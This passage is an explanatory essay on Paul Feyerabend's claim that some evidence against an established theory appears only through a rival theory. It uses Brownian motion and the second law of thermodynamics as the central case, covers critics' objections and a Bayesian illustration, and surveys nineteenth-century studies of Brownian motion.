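# Feyerabend's argument that some evidence against a theory can be found only with a rival theory

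## The second law, the kinetic theory and the consistency condition

Scientists usually test an accepted theory by looking for observations that contradict its predictions. The philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994) argued that this procedure can miss errors, because some observations count against a theory only for people who already have a different theory. He therefore urged scientists to invent rivals to their best theories before any problems with those theories appear.

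Feyerabend's main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic grains suspended in still water. Microscopists knew of this motion for most of the nineteenth century. During that century physicists also adopted the second law of thermodynamics, which the motion violates, according to Feyerabend. For decades nobody could show that the two were in conflict. The dispute is over whether anyone could have shown it without the kinetic theory, the rival theory of heat that was eventually used to do so.

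In this section, T is the established theory under test, and T′ is a rival theory that contradicts T somewhere in the domain they share. (Feyerabend uses the letters the other way round, with T′ for the older theory.) In the main example, T is the nineteenth-century science of heat, including its second law.

### What the second law forbids

A steam engine takes heat from a boiler, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to a colder body. The second law of thermodynamics makes the colder body necessary. In the version that goes back to William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, the law states that no cyclic process can have as its only result the complete conversion of heat from a single source into work.

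The word "cyclic" matters. A gas that pushes out a piston in a warm room can turn heat from the room wholly into work, once. But the gas ends up occupying more space than before, and to push it back at the same temperature costs at least as much work as the expansion yielded. An engine has to return to its starting state and go round again, and for that it needs a temperature difference. If θ₁ is the absolute temperature of the hot body and θ₂ that of the cold one, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

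1 − θ₂/θ₁.

The limit is about 21 per cent for an engine working between boiling water and a room at 20 °C. With a single heat source, the temperatures θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, so the limit is zero.

Physicists distinguish two kinds of perpetual motion machine, both impossible. The first kind would create energy out of nothing. The second kind would draw heat from its surroundings, at one temperature, and turn all of it into work. A ship that drove its propellers by cooling the sea would be a machine of the second kind. It would conserve energy, so only the second law rules it out.

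Water resists the motion of a Brownian particle, a small grain suspended in it. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, the resistance is so strong relative to the grain's mass that after a single push the grain would lose most of its speed in less than a ten-millionth of a second. To keep moving for hours, it needs a continuous supply of energy. If that energy comes from the heat of the water, and the water is at the same temperature throughout, then heat from a single source is turning into motion and doing work against the resistance. On that ground Feyerabend, in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962), called the Brownian particle a perpetual motion machine of the second kind whose existence refutes the second law. "Machine" is a strong word, since the grain returns to the water, as friction, whatever heat it takes, and is no practical source of power. But its motion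 still contradicts a law that allows no heat to turn into motion in a fluid at uniform temperature.

### Two theories of heat

The argument depends on that "if" and on which version of the second law is meant. The T in Feyerabend's example is phenomenological thermodynamics, the theory of heat stated in measurable bulk quantities such as temperature, pressure, volume and work. It makes no assumption about what heat consists of, and its second law has no exceptions.

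The kinetic theory, Feyerabend's T′, holds that heat is the random motion of molecules. The laws of heat then become statements about averages over many collisions, and the second law becomes a statement of probability. For example, each molecule in a box of gas moves at random and is as likely to be in the left half as in the right, so the chance of finding all N molecules on the left at a given instant is (1/2)ᴺ. If the gas did gather there, and somebody slid in a piston at that instant, the gas could push the piston back across the box, drawing heat from the surroundings and doing work. The gas would then fill the box as it did at the start, completing a cycle that turned heat from a single source into work, which Kelvin's form of the law forbids.

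According to the kinetic theory, all the molecules of a gas can gather by chance in a given half of their container. For ten molecules the probability is about one in a thousand, and for a hundred it is below one in 10³⁰. A cubic centimetre of ordinary air holds more than 10¹⁹ molecules, so the probability is small enough to ignore in practice. Nor does the theory imply that waiting for such fluctuations would yield a useful engine, since they are unpredictable and the next may undo the last. In the kinetic theory the second law holds with overwhelming probability, whereas in phenomenological thermodynamics it always holds.

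The difference between "always" and "overwhelmingly probably" has no practical importance for boilers and pistons, and no measurement on a steam engine could have revealed it. It matters in very small systems, where random impacts fail to cancel, and a grain visible under a microscope is small enough. Einstein calculated the expected size of the effect in 1905. Even without that calculation, the two theories contradict each other, so anyone who considered the phenomenological law established had a reason to distrust the kinetic theory before any experiment.

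Some physicists did reason this way. Ernst Mach, an influential critic of atomism, observed in his book on the theory of heat that a purely mechanical system of elastic atoms contains nothing that really corresponds to the increase of entropy, the quantity whose growth expresses the second law. If such a system lay behind heat, violations of the law ought to be possible. Feyerabend reads the passage as a hint not to take the mechanical hypothesis too seriously. Mach's premise was correct, and supporters of the kinetic theory later argued from much the same premise, but Mach counted the conflict with the second law as evidence against the kinetic theory.

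### The consistency condition

Feyerabend calls the rule behind that verdict the consistency condition. In the third edition of *Against Method* (1993), he defines it as the demand that new hypotheses agree with accepted theories. Under his fuller 1962 wording, a theory is admissible in a given domain only if it contains the theories already in use there or is at least consistent with them. A new theory that fits every observation still fails the condition if it contradicts a well-confirmed predecessor.

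The consistency condition has some merit, and *Against Method* presents the case for it fairly. Replacing a working theory takes a lot of work. People have to learn a new formalism, rewrite textbooks and reinterpret old experiments, and they gain nothing if the new theory does no better on the known facts. On this view, only a disagreement with the facts is a pressing reason for change, so researchers should gather facts and leave the invention of alternatives until they find such a disagreement. Many working scientists would consider this sensible, whatever they think of the rule in its strict form.

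Feyerabend traced the condition back at least to Aristotle, but his main historical target was Isaac Newton, to whom he attributed the advice to bring in alternatives only after refutations have discredited the accepted theory. The fourth of the rules of reasoning in Newton's *Principia* fits the description well enough. It tells the investigator to hold to propositions gathered from phenomena by induction, whatever contrary hypotheses anyone may imagine, until further phenomena correct them or reveal exceptions. Phenomena may overturn a law, in other words, and a rival hypothesis alone may not. (Feyerabend adds that Newton constantly violated the condition himself.)

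Feyerabend found the consistency condition implicit in twentieth-century philosophers' accounts of explanation. Ernest Nagel held that one science reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the assumptions of the other. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that what is explained must follow logically from what explains it. Suppose that a new theory has to explain the success of T, and that explaining T means deducing it. A consistent theory that entails T cannot also contradict T, so a new theory that contradicts T cannot explain it and is ruled out, as the consistency condition requires.

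Hempel's work on confirmation supplied a second argument for the consistency condition. He required that an observation report never confirm two hypotheses that contradict each other. So if the data already confirm T, they cannot confirm a T′ that contradicts it, however well T′ fits them. On the modest principle that scientists should admit only theories with some confirmation, they must then reject T′.

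Feyerabend infers the consistency condition from what these philosophers wrote, and he concedes this when he says they adopt it "at least by implication". Nagel, Hempel and Oppenheim were analysing finished explanations, not telling physicists what to work on, and somebody could accept their analysis and still encourage rival theories. The charge applies better to those who used the condition to close off a line of research.

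Feyerabend's contemporary example was quantum mechanics. On the orthodox or Copenhagen interpretation, associated mainly with Niels Bohr, chance in atomic events is irreducible. A minority, among them David Bohm, Louis de Broglie and Jean-Pierre Vigier, hoped to find a deterministic level underneath. Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, replied that a deterministic theory would have to be entirely different from the present one, and left determinists to worry about how this was possible without sacrificing "a whole treasure of well-established results". Feyerabend points out that Born was assuming that a theory which contradicts quantum mechanics must give up its successes.

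He found the same assumption in quantum theory's treatment of measurement. It requires large objects such as measuring instruments to obey certain classical laws exactly, so that a pointer always has a definite position even though its particles behave quite differently. To meet this requirement, physicists added abrupt jumps to the smooth changes that Schrödinger's equation describes. Approximate agreement with the classical laws would have fitted everything anyone had observed.

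An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* notes that he credited the orthodox physicists with good factual arguments that only their view was compatible with the experimental results of the day. He objected to what they inferred from this.

### Galileo's law and Newton's theory

If science had followed the consistency condition, it would have had to reject some of its greatest successes. Feyerabend's simplest example is Newton's explanation of Galileo's law of falling bodies, which philosophers liked to cite as a model of orderly reduction.

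Galileo's law has a body near the ground fall, in the absence of air, with constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the pull of the earth weakens with distance from its centre. If g is the acceleration at the ground and R the radius of the earth, the acceleration at height h (leaving the earth's rotation aside) is

g × R²/(R + h)² ≈ g × (1 − 2h/R).

With R at about 6,370 kilometres and h at 100 metres, the correction 2h/R is about 0.00003. The acceleration therefore increases very slightly as the body falls. Under Galileo's law it is constant, so the two accounts cannot both be exactly right.

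No instrument of the period could have detected this. A stone takes about 4.5 seconds to fall 100 metres, and someone who assumes the ground-level acceleration all the way down will get that time wrong by about 60 millionths of a second. Galileo claimed that his repeated timings of balls on inclined planes agreed to within a tenth of a pulse beat, which is more than a thousand times larger than that error.

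Newton's theory entails a law slightly different from Galileo's, though seventeenth-century experimenters could not have told the two apart. Deriving Galileo's law exactly would require a false premise, such as that the height of the fall is zero compared with the radius of the earth. Feyerabend says that, in the same way, Newton's mechanics contradicts Kepler's laws of planetary motion, wave optics contradicts the optics of straight rays, and statistical thermodynamics contradicts the phenomenological second law.

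The usual reply is that explanation is only approximate, and that Newton's theory explains the original law by yielding a corrected one and showing why the original worked so well. That is probably enough for an explanation. But this reply gives up the requirement of strict deduction, and the argument from explanation to the consistency condition depends on that requirement. The condition fails as an account of how physics has replaced its theories.

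The example does not fully support Feyerabend's conclusion about evidence, though. A better clock and a tall enough tower would have let an experimenter who had never heard of Newton find the error in Galileo's law. Such an experiment is a direct test, which compares T with observation without using a rival to T. The instruments of the time were not good enough for this test, but better ones could make it possible. Feyerabend makes the stronger claim that a direct test is out of reach for the Brownian grain.

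### Anomalies and refuting evidence

That claim depends on a distinction between anomalies and refuting evidence. An anomaly is an observation that seems to conflict with T but that nobody has shown to refute it. Refuting evidence gives good reason to believe T is false. An observation can be an anomaly for a long time and then become refuting evidence, or it can stop counting against T.

Physics always has anomalies, and scientists are often right to tolerate them. In 1906 Walter Kaufmann published measurements on fast electrons and declared them incompatible with the fundamental assumption of Lorentz and Einstein, which became the core of special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz thought he would very likely have to abandon the assumption. Einstein kept it, and Max Planck reanalysed the experiment and concluded that it did not decide the matter. A researcher who treated every such conflict as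 a refutation would have discarded relativity within about a year.

The moving grain was at most an anomaly for phenomenological thermodynamics as long as its source of energy remained unknown. The second law rules out motion driven by the heat of the water, but it allows motion caused by a faint current, a vibration of the table or the warmth of the lamp. A defender of the law could always reasonably suppose some cause of this sort. The motion would refute the law only if somebody showed that the energy came from the heat of the water. Feyerabend guessed that without the kinetic theory physicists would have gone on treating the grain as "an oddity", much as they treated the strange effects reported by the Viennese experimenter Felix Ehrenhaft.

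The thesis does not rest only on a guess about what physicists would have done, which is hard to check. The newer Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paul Feyerabend*, summarizes it as the claim that an anomaly can sometimes refute an established theory only after somebody has invented an alternative explanation of the anomaly. Without a theory of molecules, people could see the grain move and find its motion puzzling, but Feyerabend denied that they could have established that the second law was false.

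## Feyerabend's argument, premise by premise

Feyerabend thought nobody could have shown this directly, because nobody could make the necessary measurements. An experimenter would have to track the grain's exact path to find how much energy it gained and how much it used against the water's resistance. They would also have to measure the heat leaving the surrounding water and show that it matched the energy the grain gained. Feyerabend allowed in 1962 that a rare, large fluctuation might move enough heat for an instrument to detect. But nobody could repeat such an event at will, so physicists would have had good reason to doubt the result.

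In 1964 and 1965 Feyerabend turned the example into a general schema. *Feyerabend's rule and dark matter* (Merritt, 2021) quotes both versions. The 1965 version goes roughly as follows.

1. T entails C.
2. C is false. The actual state of affairs is C′, and no experiment can distinguish C′ from C.
3. C′, but not C, "triggers, or causes" a process M that is easy to observe and perhaps already well known.
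4. A rival theory, T′, entails C′ and connects it with M.
5. Independent evidence confirms T′, which also promises to be a satisfactory substitute for T wherever T still holds.

If all five hold, the success of T′ is a reason to believe C′, and therefore a reason to reject T.

In the Brownian case, C is the statement that no heat turns into motion in water at a uniform temperature, and C′ is the statement that tiny amounts constantly do. M is the visible jiggling of the grain. T′ is the kinetic theory, which gained independent support when Jean Perrin and others confirmed its predictions about how the grains wander.

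Feyerabend called the result an indirect refutation. The word "indirect" matters because T′ might make many correct predictions and still be wrong about C′, so its success cannot disprove T the way a counterexample disproves a theorem. But its success can give good reason to think T false, and refuting evidence doesn't have to do more than that.

Feyerabend stated the second premise in stronger and weaker forms. In one 1964 paper he assumed that the laws of nature forbid any equipment that could tell the two states of affairs apart. In another paper that year he assumed only that the difference is far too small for experimenters to detect. With patience and better instruments, experimenters could eventually find the difference without a rival theory if the barrier is merely technical, as it was for Galileo's law of fall, but not if it is a law of nature. In *Against Method* Feyerabend takes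 the stronger position on Brownian motion, attributing the impossibility to the structure of the world. Still, a physicist who held only T could hardly have known whether the barrier was permanent, and had no obvious reason to suspect that there was a difference to detect.

### What the consistency condition costs

Feyerabend also had a simpler argument against the consistency condition. Observers have tested T at a finite number of points, each time within some margin of error. A rival that agrees with T at those points, within that margin, but differs from it elsewhere has the same evidence in its favour. The consistency condition still excludes the rival, even though the only reason to prefer T is that somebody thought of it first.

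Feyerabend admitted that this does not go very deep. It shows that the facts cannot exclude the rival, but a defender of the condition can still reply that scientists would do better to collect more facts than to add a second theory with incomplete support.

This reply assumes that the facts that bear on a theory are available whether or not anyone considers alternatives to it. Feyerabend called this assumption the autonomy principle. The principle allows facts to depend on some theory, as a thermometer reading depends on a theory of thermometers. It rules out only facts that bear on T but are unavailable to people who lack a rival to T. Feyerabend knew of nobody who had stated the principle explicitly, but he thought that nearly every account of testing relied on it.

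The five-step schema describes a case in which the autonomy principle fails. Since T′ entails C′ and T entails C, the two theories contradict each other, and the consistency condition rules T′ out. Without T′, nobody connects M with C′, and M remains at most an anomaly. The condition is meant to keep scientists close to the facts, but here it keeps them from using M to test T.

Feyerabend expressed this loss in terms of empirical content, an idea he took from Karl Popper, the philosopher who made attempted refutation central to scientific method. Popper equated a theory's empirical content with the observation statements it forbids (Tambolo 2015, *A tale of three theories*). A theory that forbids more gives more information about the world and runs a greater risk of being wrong. Feyerabend held that the basic principle of empiricism is that scientists should increase the content of their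 knowledge as far as possible. He concluded that they should test sets of "partly overlapping, factually adequate, but mutually inconsistent theories", and that an empiricist who enforces the consistency condition slowly turns a favourite theory into metaphysics.

Feyerabend's use of the word "content" raises a difficulty, because adding a rival theory does not change what the original theory forbids. Phenomenological thermodynamics forbade the conversion of heat into motion in water at a uniform temperature long before anyone had worked out the kinetic theory. Popper also did not take a theory's content to depend on its rivals. Feyerabend foresaw the objection that content cannot grow unless the theory itself changes. He answered in a footnote that experience never fully determines the interpretation of a physical theory, so the empirical part of the interpretation can grow.

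That answer relies on much of his theory of meaning, which the argument doesn't need. Even if rivals left the content of T unchanged and only increased the number of tests that people can actually carry out, the consistency condition would still deprive scientists of tests, and an empiricist would still have reason to drop it.

### Popper, Bohm and the quantum debate

In a 1962 essay, Feyerabend credited Popper with having already made the point that refuting a theory takes at least one other theory. He said Popper had done so in lectures on scientific method that Feyerabend attended in 1948 and 1952. Tambolo notes that Feyerabend removed this acknowledgement when he reprinted the essay in 1981, by which time he had become one of Popper's fiercest critics.

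Feyerabend's argument owes a clear debt to Popper, who held that scientists falsify a theory only when they accept a low-level hypothesis that describes a reproducible effect and contradicts the theory. A single stray observation is not enough, so even on Popper's account one theory overthrows another. John Preston, who wrote a book on Feyerabend, observed that Feyerabend saw no reason to stop at low-level hypotheses and thought that complete, high-level theories provided the best criticism. Karim Bschir, in a study that Tambolo draws on, concludes that Feyerabend's pluralism extends ideas already present in Popper's *Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Bschir also points out that Feyerabend hardly ever accused Popper of holding the view under attack, that scientists test a single theory against given facts. A follower of Popper can therefore accept that rivals make tests more severe, though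 Popper never explicitly recommended multiplying rivals to make a theory more testable.

Popper had added that the other theory need not be spelled out, since it can be part of the background knowledge that experimenters take for granted. Feyerabend reported this qualification but made little use of it. The qualification makes it much easier to agree that every refutation involves a second theory, but it also weakens the case for inventing new theories, because in many experiments the background knowledge may already be enough.

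Feyerabend credited Bohm and Vigier, critics of orthodox quantum mechanics, with the idea that a fairly complicated theory may be impossible to refute directly, for empirical reasons. In *Pluralism and Anarchism in Quantum Physics*, van Strien (2019) argues that Feyerabend developed his case for rival theories largely in response to the treatment Bohm received.

In 1952 Bohm published a deterministic account of quantum phenomena, in which particles always have definite positions. He presented it in 1957 at a symposium in Bristol that Feyerabend helped to organise. Léon Rosenfeld, a close associate of Niels Bohr, spoke next. Without examining Bohm's proposal in detail, he argued that a physical theory generally has only one possible interpretation and that all the evidence pointed away from a deeper level. Even some physicists who did not favour Bohm's approach thought Rosenfeld had gone too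 far in excluding it. Bohm moved to Bristol a few months later, and he and Feyerabend met regularly to discuss physics and philosophy.

In 1961 Feyerabend applied the argument to quantum mechanics in a letter to Thomas Kuhn, whose *Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he was reading in draft. Orthodox physicists refused to consider alternatives, arguing that quantum mechanics had not yet met any anomaly serious enough to require them. Feyerabend, following Bohm, replied that such anomalies might be of a kind that "could be discovered only with the help of alternatives". If so, the absence of known anomalies is a poor reason for doing without alternatives. In his 1962 essay he warned that insisting on the consistency condition might protect the uncertainties of quantum mechanics from refutation forever.

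Bohm and Jeffrey Bub made a similar case in a 1966 paper. They argued that physicists who stay within the framework of quantum mechanics ask only the questions that make sense there and consider only the corresponding experiments, so they are unlikely to test its basic postulates. Bohm and Bub therefore recommended developing rival theories, including some that nobody seriously believed to be right.

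Bohm's theory of 1952 did not meet the conditions of Feyerabend's schema. It led to no new predictions, so many working physicists ignored it, and it could gain no independent confirmation. Bohm regarded it as a starting point that might eventually lead to testable differences. The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson was unimpressed. He pointed out that physicists had no working alternative to the orthodox theory and would be unreasonable to give up a theory that worked. Feyerabend answered that Copernicus had been right to take up Aristarchus's idea of a moving earth, even though astronomers had developed the earth-centred system in much greater detail. These positions are compatible, because Hanson was talking about which theory physicists should use, and Feyerabend mainly about which theories somebody should be developing.

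Feyerabend later lost confidence in applying the argument to quantum mechanics. After he presented it in Hamburg, in 1965 by one of his accounts, the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker replied with a detailed history of how the orthodox theory arose and which problems it had solved. Feyerabend recalled that his own arguments were good but seemed to take place "in outer space", with no connection to scientific practice. He continued to favour a variety of theories, but he stopped claiming that quantum physicists especially needed them. The schema describes how a flaw can stay hidden, but it is not a way to determine whether a particular theory has one.

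### Three claims about rivals

Feyerabend's writings on this subject contain three different claims, and evidence for one of them is not always evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that rivals suggest where to look. Oriti, a physicist who works on quantum gravity, where experiments are scarce, defends it in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017). A rival may suggest a test of the accepted theory that nobody had thought of, even though the accepted theory contains all the concepts the test requires. A discrepancy that is negligible under the accepted theory may also be central under a rival. The rival is useful in both cases but not indispensable, since somebody might have thought of the same test by luck or by working through the accepted theory's consequences.

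A much stronger claim is that some facts cannot be shown to refute T without a rival. In *Against Method*, Feyerabend asks two questions about Brownian motion. The first is whether physicists could have discovered without the kinetic theory that the grain was relevant to the second law, and he says we do not know. The second is whether they could have demonstrated without that theory that the grain refutes the law. He says they could not, because nobody could make the necessary measurements. The claim that a rival is necessary therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise of the schema.

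Feyerabend's remaining claim, in a 1965 passage that Merritt quotes, is that refutation by a successful alternative is much stronger than a direct clash between theory and fact. After a direct clash, somebody may still find another explanation for the apparent failure. A successful rival explains why T failed, which makes it much harder to keep waiting for a different explanation. The claim could hold even where a direct test is possible. For example, an experimenter who found a discrepancy in Galileo's law with a better clock would probably persuade more people by also explaining that gravity weakens with height.

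The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene coined the name "anomaly importation thesis" for the claim that rival theories reveal anomalies in established ones. The name fits the Brownian case if "import" is read fairly loosely. Microscopists already knew about the puzzling motion, but the kinetic theory made it a difficulty for the second law. The thesis alone does not imply that a rival is needed to turn an anomaly into a refutation.

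Feyerabend's wording also varies. In the summary at the head of the third chapter of *Against Method*, he refers to evidence that scientists cannot obtain "in any other way". Later in the chapter he writes more cautiously that the invention of alternatives "may have to precede the production of refuting facts". A single historical example can support only the cautious version. That version is enough to show that scientists should not forbid rivals or put them off until T is in trouble, because T may have a flaw that nobody can demonstrate without a rival. Scientists cannot tell in advance which theories have such a flaw, since C and C′ look the same to anyone who has only T.

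The cautious wording leaves open how common such flaws are. Feyerabend says the Brownian example seems to him typical of fairly general theories, but he does not count cases. A field that neglects rivals runs a serious risk if hidden flaws are frequent, but it might reasonably devote nearly all of its effort to direct tests if they are very rare.

### A worked example

The example below uses invented numbers to show what a rival can add to the evidence, and it treats T and T′ as the only options. It relies on Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. The rule multiplies each theory's initial probability by the probability that the theory gives to the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

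Suppose physicists begin with a probability of 0.9 for T and 0.1 for T′. They then observe unexplained motion in the water. Under T the probability of seeing such motion is 0.3, which covers all the outside causes that a defender could suggest. Under T′ the probability is 0.9. The new probability of T is

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.27 / 0.36 = 0.75.

T has lost some ground and is still the better bet. At this stage the motion is an anomaly.

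T′ also yields a quantitative prediction, for instance about how far the grains will wander in a minute, and measurements confirm it. Suppose that a result so close to the predicted value has a probability of 0.8 under T′. T gives no reason to expect that value rather than many others, so under T the probability is 0.01. Starting now from 0.75, the probability of T becomes

(0.75 × 0.01) / (0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.0075 / 0.2075 ≈ 0.04.

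On these numbers, the two observations together refute T in the sense that they give good reason to believe it false. The result does not depend much on the generous initial probability given to T′. Someone who began with a probability of 0.99 for T would end at about 0.29, and one more success of the same kind would leave T with very little probability.

Now suppose that nobody has thought of T′. The 0.1 not assigned to T then covers the possibility that some unknown theory is true, and no one can calculate how probable the motion would be under a theory that no one has formulated. A physicist who guessed 0.3, the same as under T, would leave T at 0.9. The low figure of 0.01 does not count against T by itself either. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and no one takes this as evidence that the dealer cheated. A result that is improbable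 under T is evidence against T only if some alternative makes it more probable. Without T′ there would also have been no prediction to check, and perhaps nobody would have made the measurement.

Bayes' rule doesn't help when T′ is first invented, either. People can use it to revise the probabilities of theories they already have in mind, but not to decide how much probability to give a new one. The calculation above avoids this difficulty by assuming that T′ was among the theories considered from the beginning.

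So the example partly supports Feyerabend. To count the motion as evidence against T, a physicist needs some alternative that makes the motion more likely than T does. A rough hypothesis would be enough, such as the suggestion that the grain gets its energy from the heat of the water. The large drop, from 0.75 to 0.04, requires a theory developed far enough to give a number. But if experimenters could test T directly by measuring the heat and the work, a result with zero probability under T would reduce T's probability to zero, whatever the alternatives were.

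### Laudan's objection and Worrall's questions

Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science and persistent critic of Feyerabend, objected that the schema doesn't guarantee that only T′ makes the successful predictions. T might also entail them, or might entail M, and then their success could hardly refute T. In the worked example, if T had also given the measured value a probability of 0.8, the second step would have left the probability of T unchanged at 0.75.

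Laudan is right that the schema needs a further condition, but adding one raises a problem about what T implies for M. If T entails M, then M is no evidence against T. If T entails that M will not happen, then M refutes T directly and no rival is needed. The remaining cases are those in which T, together with what people know at the time, implies neither that M will happen nor that it won't. That may well describe phenomenological thermodynamics and the jiggling grain, but in such cases M does not contradict T, and the evidence against T has to come from comparing it with a rival. Ronald Laymon, better known for criticising Feyerabend's historical claims, reads the schema as saying that the predictions support T′, which contradicts T, and that T therefore loses support.

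Merritt thinks this reading is reasonable but leaves something out. Feyerabend usually supposed that M already looks awkward given T, and that T′ removes the awkwardness. If so, T has some bearing on M, because it makes M somewhat surprising, as a probability of 0.3 expresses.

A defender of T may also later adjust T until it yields the result. John Worrall, a philosopher of science in the Popperian tradition, argued that when one theory accounts for some facts through adjustments to its parameters and a rival accounts for them "directly and without contrivance", the facts support only the rival. In an argument about dark matter, Merritt uses this principle to answer Laudan.

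The worked example shows why Worrall's principle is plausible. Suppose T has an adjustable parameter with a hundred equally likely settings, only one of which yields the measured value. Before the measurement, T as a whole gives that value a probability of 0.01. Afterwards a defender can choose the right setting and say that T fits perfectly, but T's original probability was divided among the hundred settings, and 99 of them have failed, so the probability of T still ends at 0.04.

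T can still gain support in the ordinary way if a parameter fitted to one set of data then predicts another. The calculation also assumes that people agree on how many settings were possible beforehand, but defenders of a theory often insist that the setting they eventually chose was the natural one all along. The same standard applies to T′, since a rival can have adjustable parameters too.

Worrall also asked what Feyerabend meant when he wrote that C′ "triggers" M. Worrall supposed it meant that C′ causes M through natural laws. Feyerabend replied that any dictionary would tell him what the word meant.

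The question deserved a better answer, because the schema needs some connection between C′ and the evidence for T′. Suppose someone joins C′ to an unrelated and very good theory of the tides and calls the combination T′. Correct predictions of high water would support the combination without giving any reason to believe C′. The 1964 version of the schema doesn't exclude this case, because it requires only successful additional predictions. Merritt suggests a reading that does exclude it, on which predictions count for more against T when the same postulates of T′ yield both the predictions and C′. The kinetic theory meets this condition, because the collisions that carry heat from the water into the grain's motion also determine how far the grain wanders.

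Worrall's causal reading raises another doubt. If C′ causes M and C does not, someone who knew this could infer C′ from M, and might know it without having a complete rival to T. A physicist might rule out currents, vibrations and the other outside causes one by one and conclude that the heat of the water was the only source left. That conclusion contradicts T, so in a sense it is already a rival, but it is closer to Popper's low-level hypotheses than to the developed theory Feyerabend had in mind. A defender of T could always suggest one more outside cause, though each suggestion would be less convincing than the last. The claim that a rival is necessary is probably most vulnerable on the question of whether such elimination could ever refute T.

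### How many rivals?

In 1965 Feyerabend drew the principle of proliferation from his argument. Under this rule, scientists should invent and elaborate theories that contradict the generally accepted view, even if it is highly confirmed. The philosopher of science Peter Achinstein and Preston both asked whether the argument justifies proliferation without limit.

The argument does not seem to support a standing instruction to produce rival theories. Lifting a ban on rivals requires only that they are sometimes useful, but an instruction to produce them requires that they are useful often enough to justify the effort. A theory has endless conceivable rivals, and a scientist who spends a year on one of them cannot spend that year on experiments. The schema also needs only one successful rival, T′, and the argument includes no estimate of how much a second or a tenth would add.

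The schema also restricts which rivals count. T′ has to cover the facts that support T, make further successful predictions and promise to be a satisfactory replacement. Read strictly, the first condition would exclude most young theories, which Feyerabend described as confined at first to a few favourable phenomena. Merritt proposes to apply the condition only where both theories are developed enough to make valid predictions. Even under this looser condition, a vague idea that contradicts T and predicts nothing does not qualify.

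Feyerabend accepted part of this. In 1965 he wrote that not all alternatives are equally suited to criticism, and he set out requirements for what he called strong alternatives, those that could displace the accepted theory. Yet in the same essay he argued for retaining refuted theories, and in the first edition of *Against Method* (1975) he suggested dropping the requirement that alternatives fit the known facts.

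Mary Hesse, reviewing one of his earlier essays, asked why, in that case, scientists should not go back to Aristotle or Voodoo for objective criticism of modern science. Feyerabend answered that progress had often come from such returns to the past. The idea that the earth moves was ancient, and most people thought it ridiculous until Copernicus revived it. The example shows that a discarded idea can become a strong rival, and perhaps that old books are worth keeping. It does not show that the idea was useful for testing Ptolemy's astronomy before Copernicus and his successors had worked it out. It also leaves out the many discarded ideas that nobody has had reason to revive.

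Oriti supports the principle of proliferation but asks for more than tolerance of unusual ideas. He thinks alternatives must be coherent and developed enough to replace the accepted theory if they fit experience better, and that researchers should put as much effort as possible into getting them there. He takes it for granted that other theories are logically possible and considers this a weak reason to doubt the accepted one. His position is closer to what the schema supports than Feyerabend's later position is. But developing even one rival to that standard can take a group of specialists many years, and they have to begin before anyone can tell whether T has a flaw for the rival to expose.

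## What was known about Brownian motion before 1905

Feyerabend's main example depends on what people knew about Brownian motion before Einstein published a quantitative theory of it in 1905. By then botanists, chemists and physicists had studied it for nearly eighty years. They had good reasons to reject many proposed causes but still disagreed about basic facts, including whether heat made the motion faster or slower.

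### Brown's "active molecules"

Robert Brown, a Scottish botanist, noticed the motion in the summer of 1827 while studying fertilisation in the plant *Clarkia pulchella*. Its pollen contains granules about six to eight thousandths of a millimetre long. Brown saw many of them moving in water when he viewed them through a simple microscope. After repeated observation, he concluded that neither currents nor evaporation moved the granules and wrote that the motion "belonged to the particle itself".

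Granules from pollen might be alive, so Brown next tested materials that were less and less likely to be alive. He found the same motion in particles from dead plants, some kept in a herbarium for a century, and in particles of burnt wood, linen and hair. Then he tried window glass, rocks of all ages, including granite, and a fragment of the Sphinx. Every mineral he could grind finely enough to float for a while in water produced moving particles. Because these particles moved in the same way as those from pollen, life could hardly be the cause.

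Duplantier (2006), in *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"*, lists several people who saw the motion before Brown. One was Jan Ingen-Housz, who in 1784 described powdered charcoal moving in a drop of alcohol and attributed the movement to evaporation. Brown's contribution was to show how general the motion was.

In September 1828 The Spectator reported the "singular discovery" that all bodies contain particles in constant motion. Brown called these particles "active molecules". Naturalists had used similar words for the supposed building blocks of living things, so several writers thought he had claimed that the particles were alive. He denied this in *Additional Remarks on Active Molecules* (1829), but could not explain what moved them.

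### Evaporation, currents, electricity and surface tension

Critics proposed many causes for Brownian motion. In 1829 the French physiologist François Raspail listed evaporation, capillary action, electricity from friction, moving air, the rumble of large towns and the observer's hands, among others. Researchers kept returning to these explanations for most of the century.

To test whether evaporation caused the motion, Brown shook water containing particles with almond oil, which broke the water into droplets as small as a two-thousandth of an inch across. Such a droplet dries up within a minute in air, but in the oil it lasted for more than an hour. Some droplets held only one particle, which had no neighbours to attract or repel it. The particles moved as vigorously as before. Brown also placed tiny droplets of oil on the surface of a water drop. The oil stayed almost still while the particles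 inside the water moved, so he could also exclude forces acting at the surface.

Currents caused by heat or light were harder to exclude. Lighting a specimen under a microscope also heats it, and uneven heating makes water circulate. In 1858 Jules Regnauld, a physics professor in Paris, proposed that the particles absorb the sun's heat and pass it to the surrounding water, creating very small currents. Christian Wiener, a professor of geometry in Karlsruhe, objected in 1863 that temperature differences even out over time, whereas the motion continued for days without weakening. Abrupt changes in the temperature of the surroundings did not affect the motion. William Stanley Jevons, the British economist and logician, saw no difference when he compared particles in near darkness with others in strong sunlight, or when he put coloured glass in the path of the light.

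Jevons thought the cause was electrical. He found the liveliest motion in the purest water, and nearly every salt, acid or alkali he added reduced it. Most of these substances make water conduct electricity. Ammonia, which barely does so, left the motion unchanged. The argument was reasonable, but dissolved acids can also make the particles clump together, and clumps move less than single particles. Jevons's experiments did not separate the two effects.

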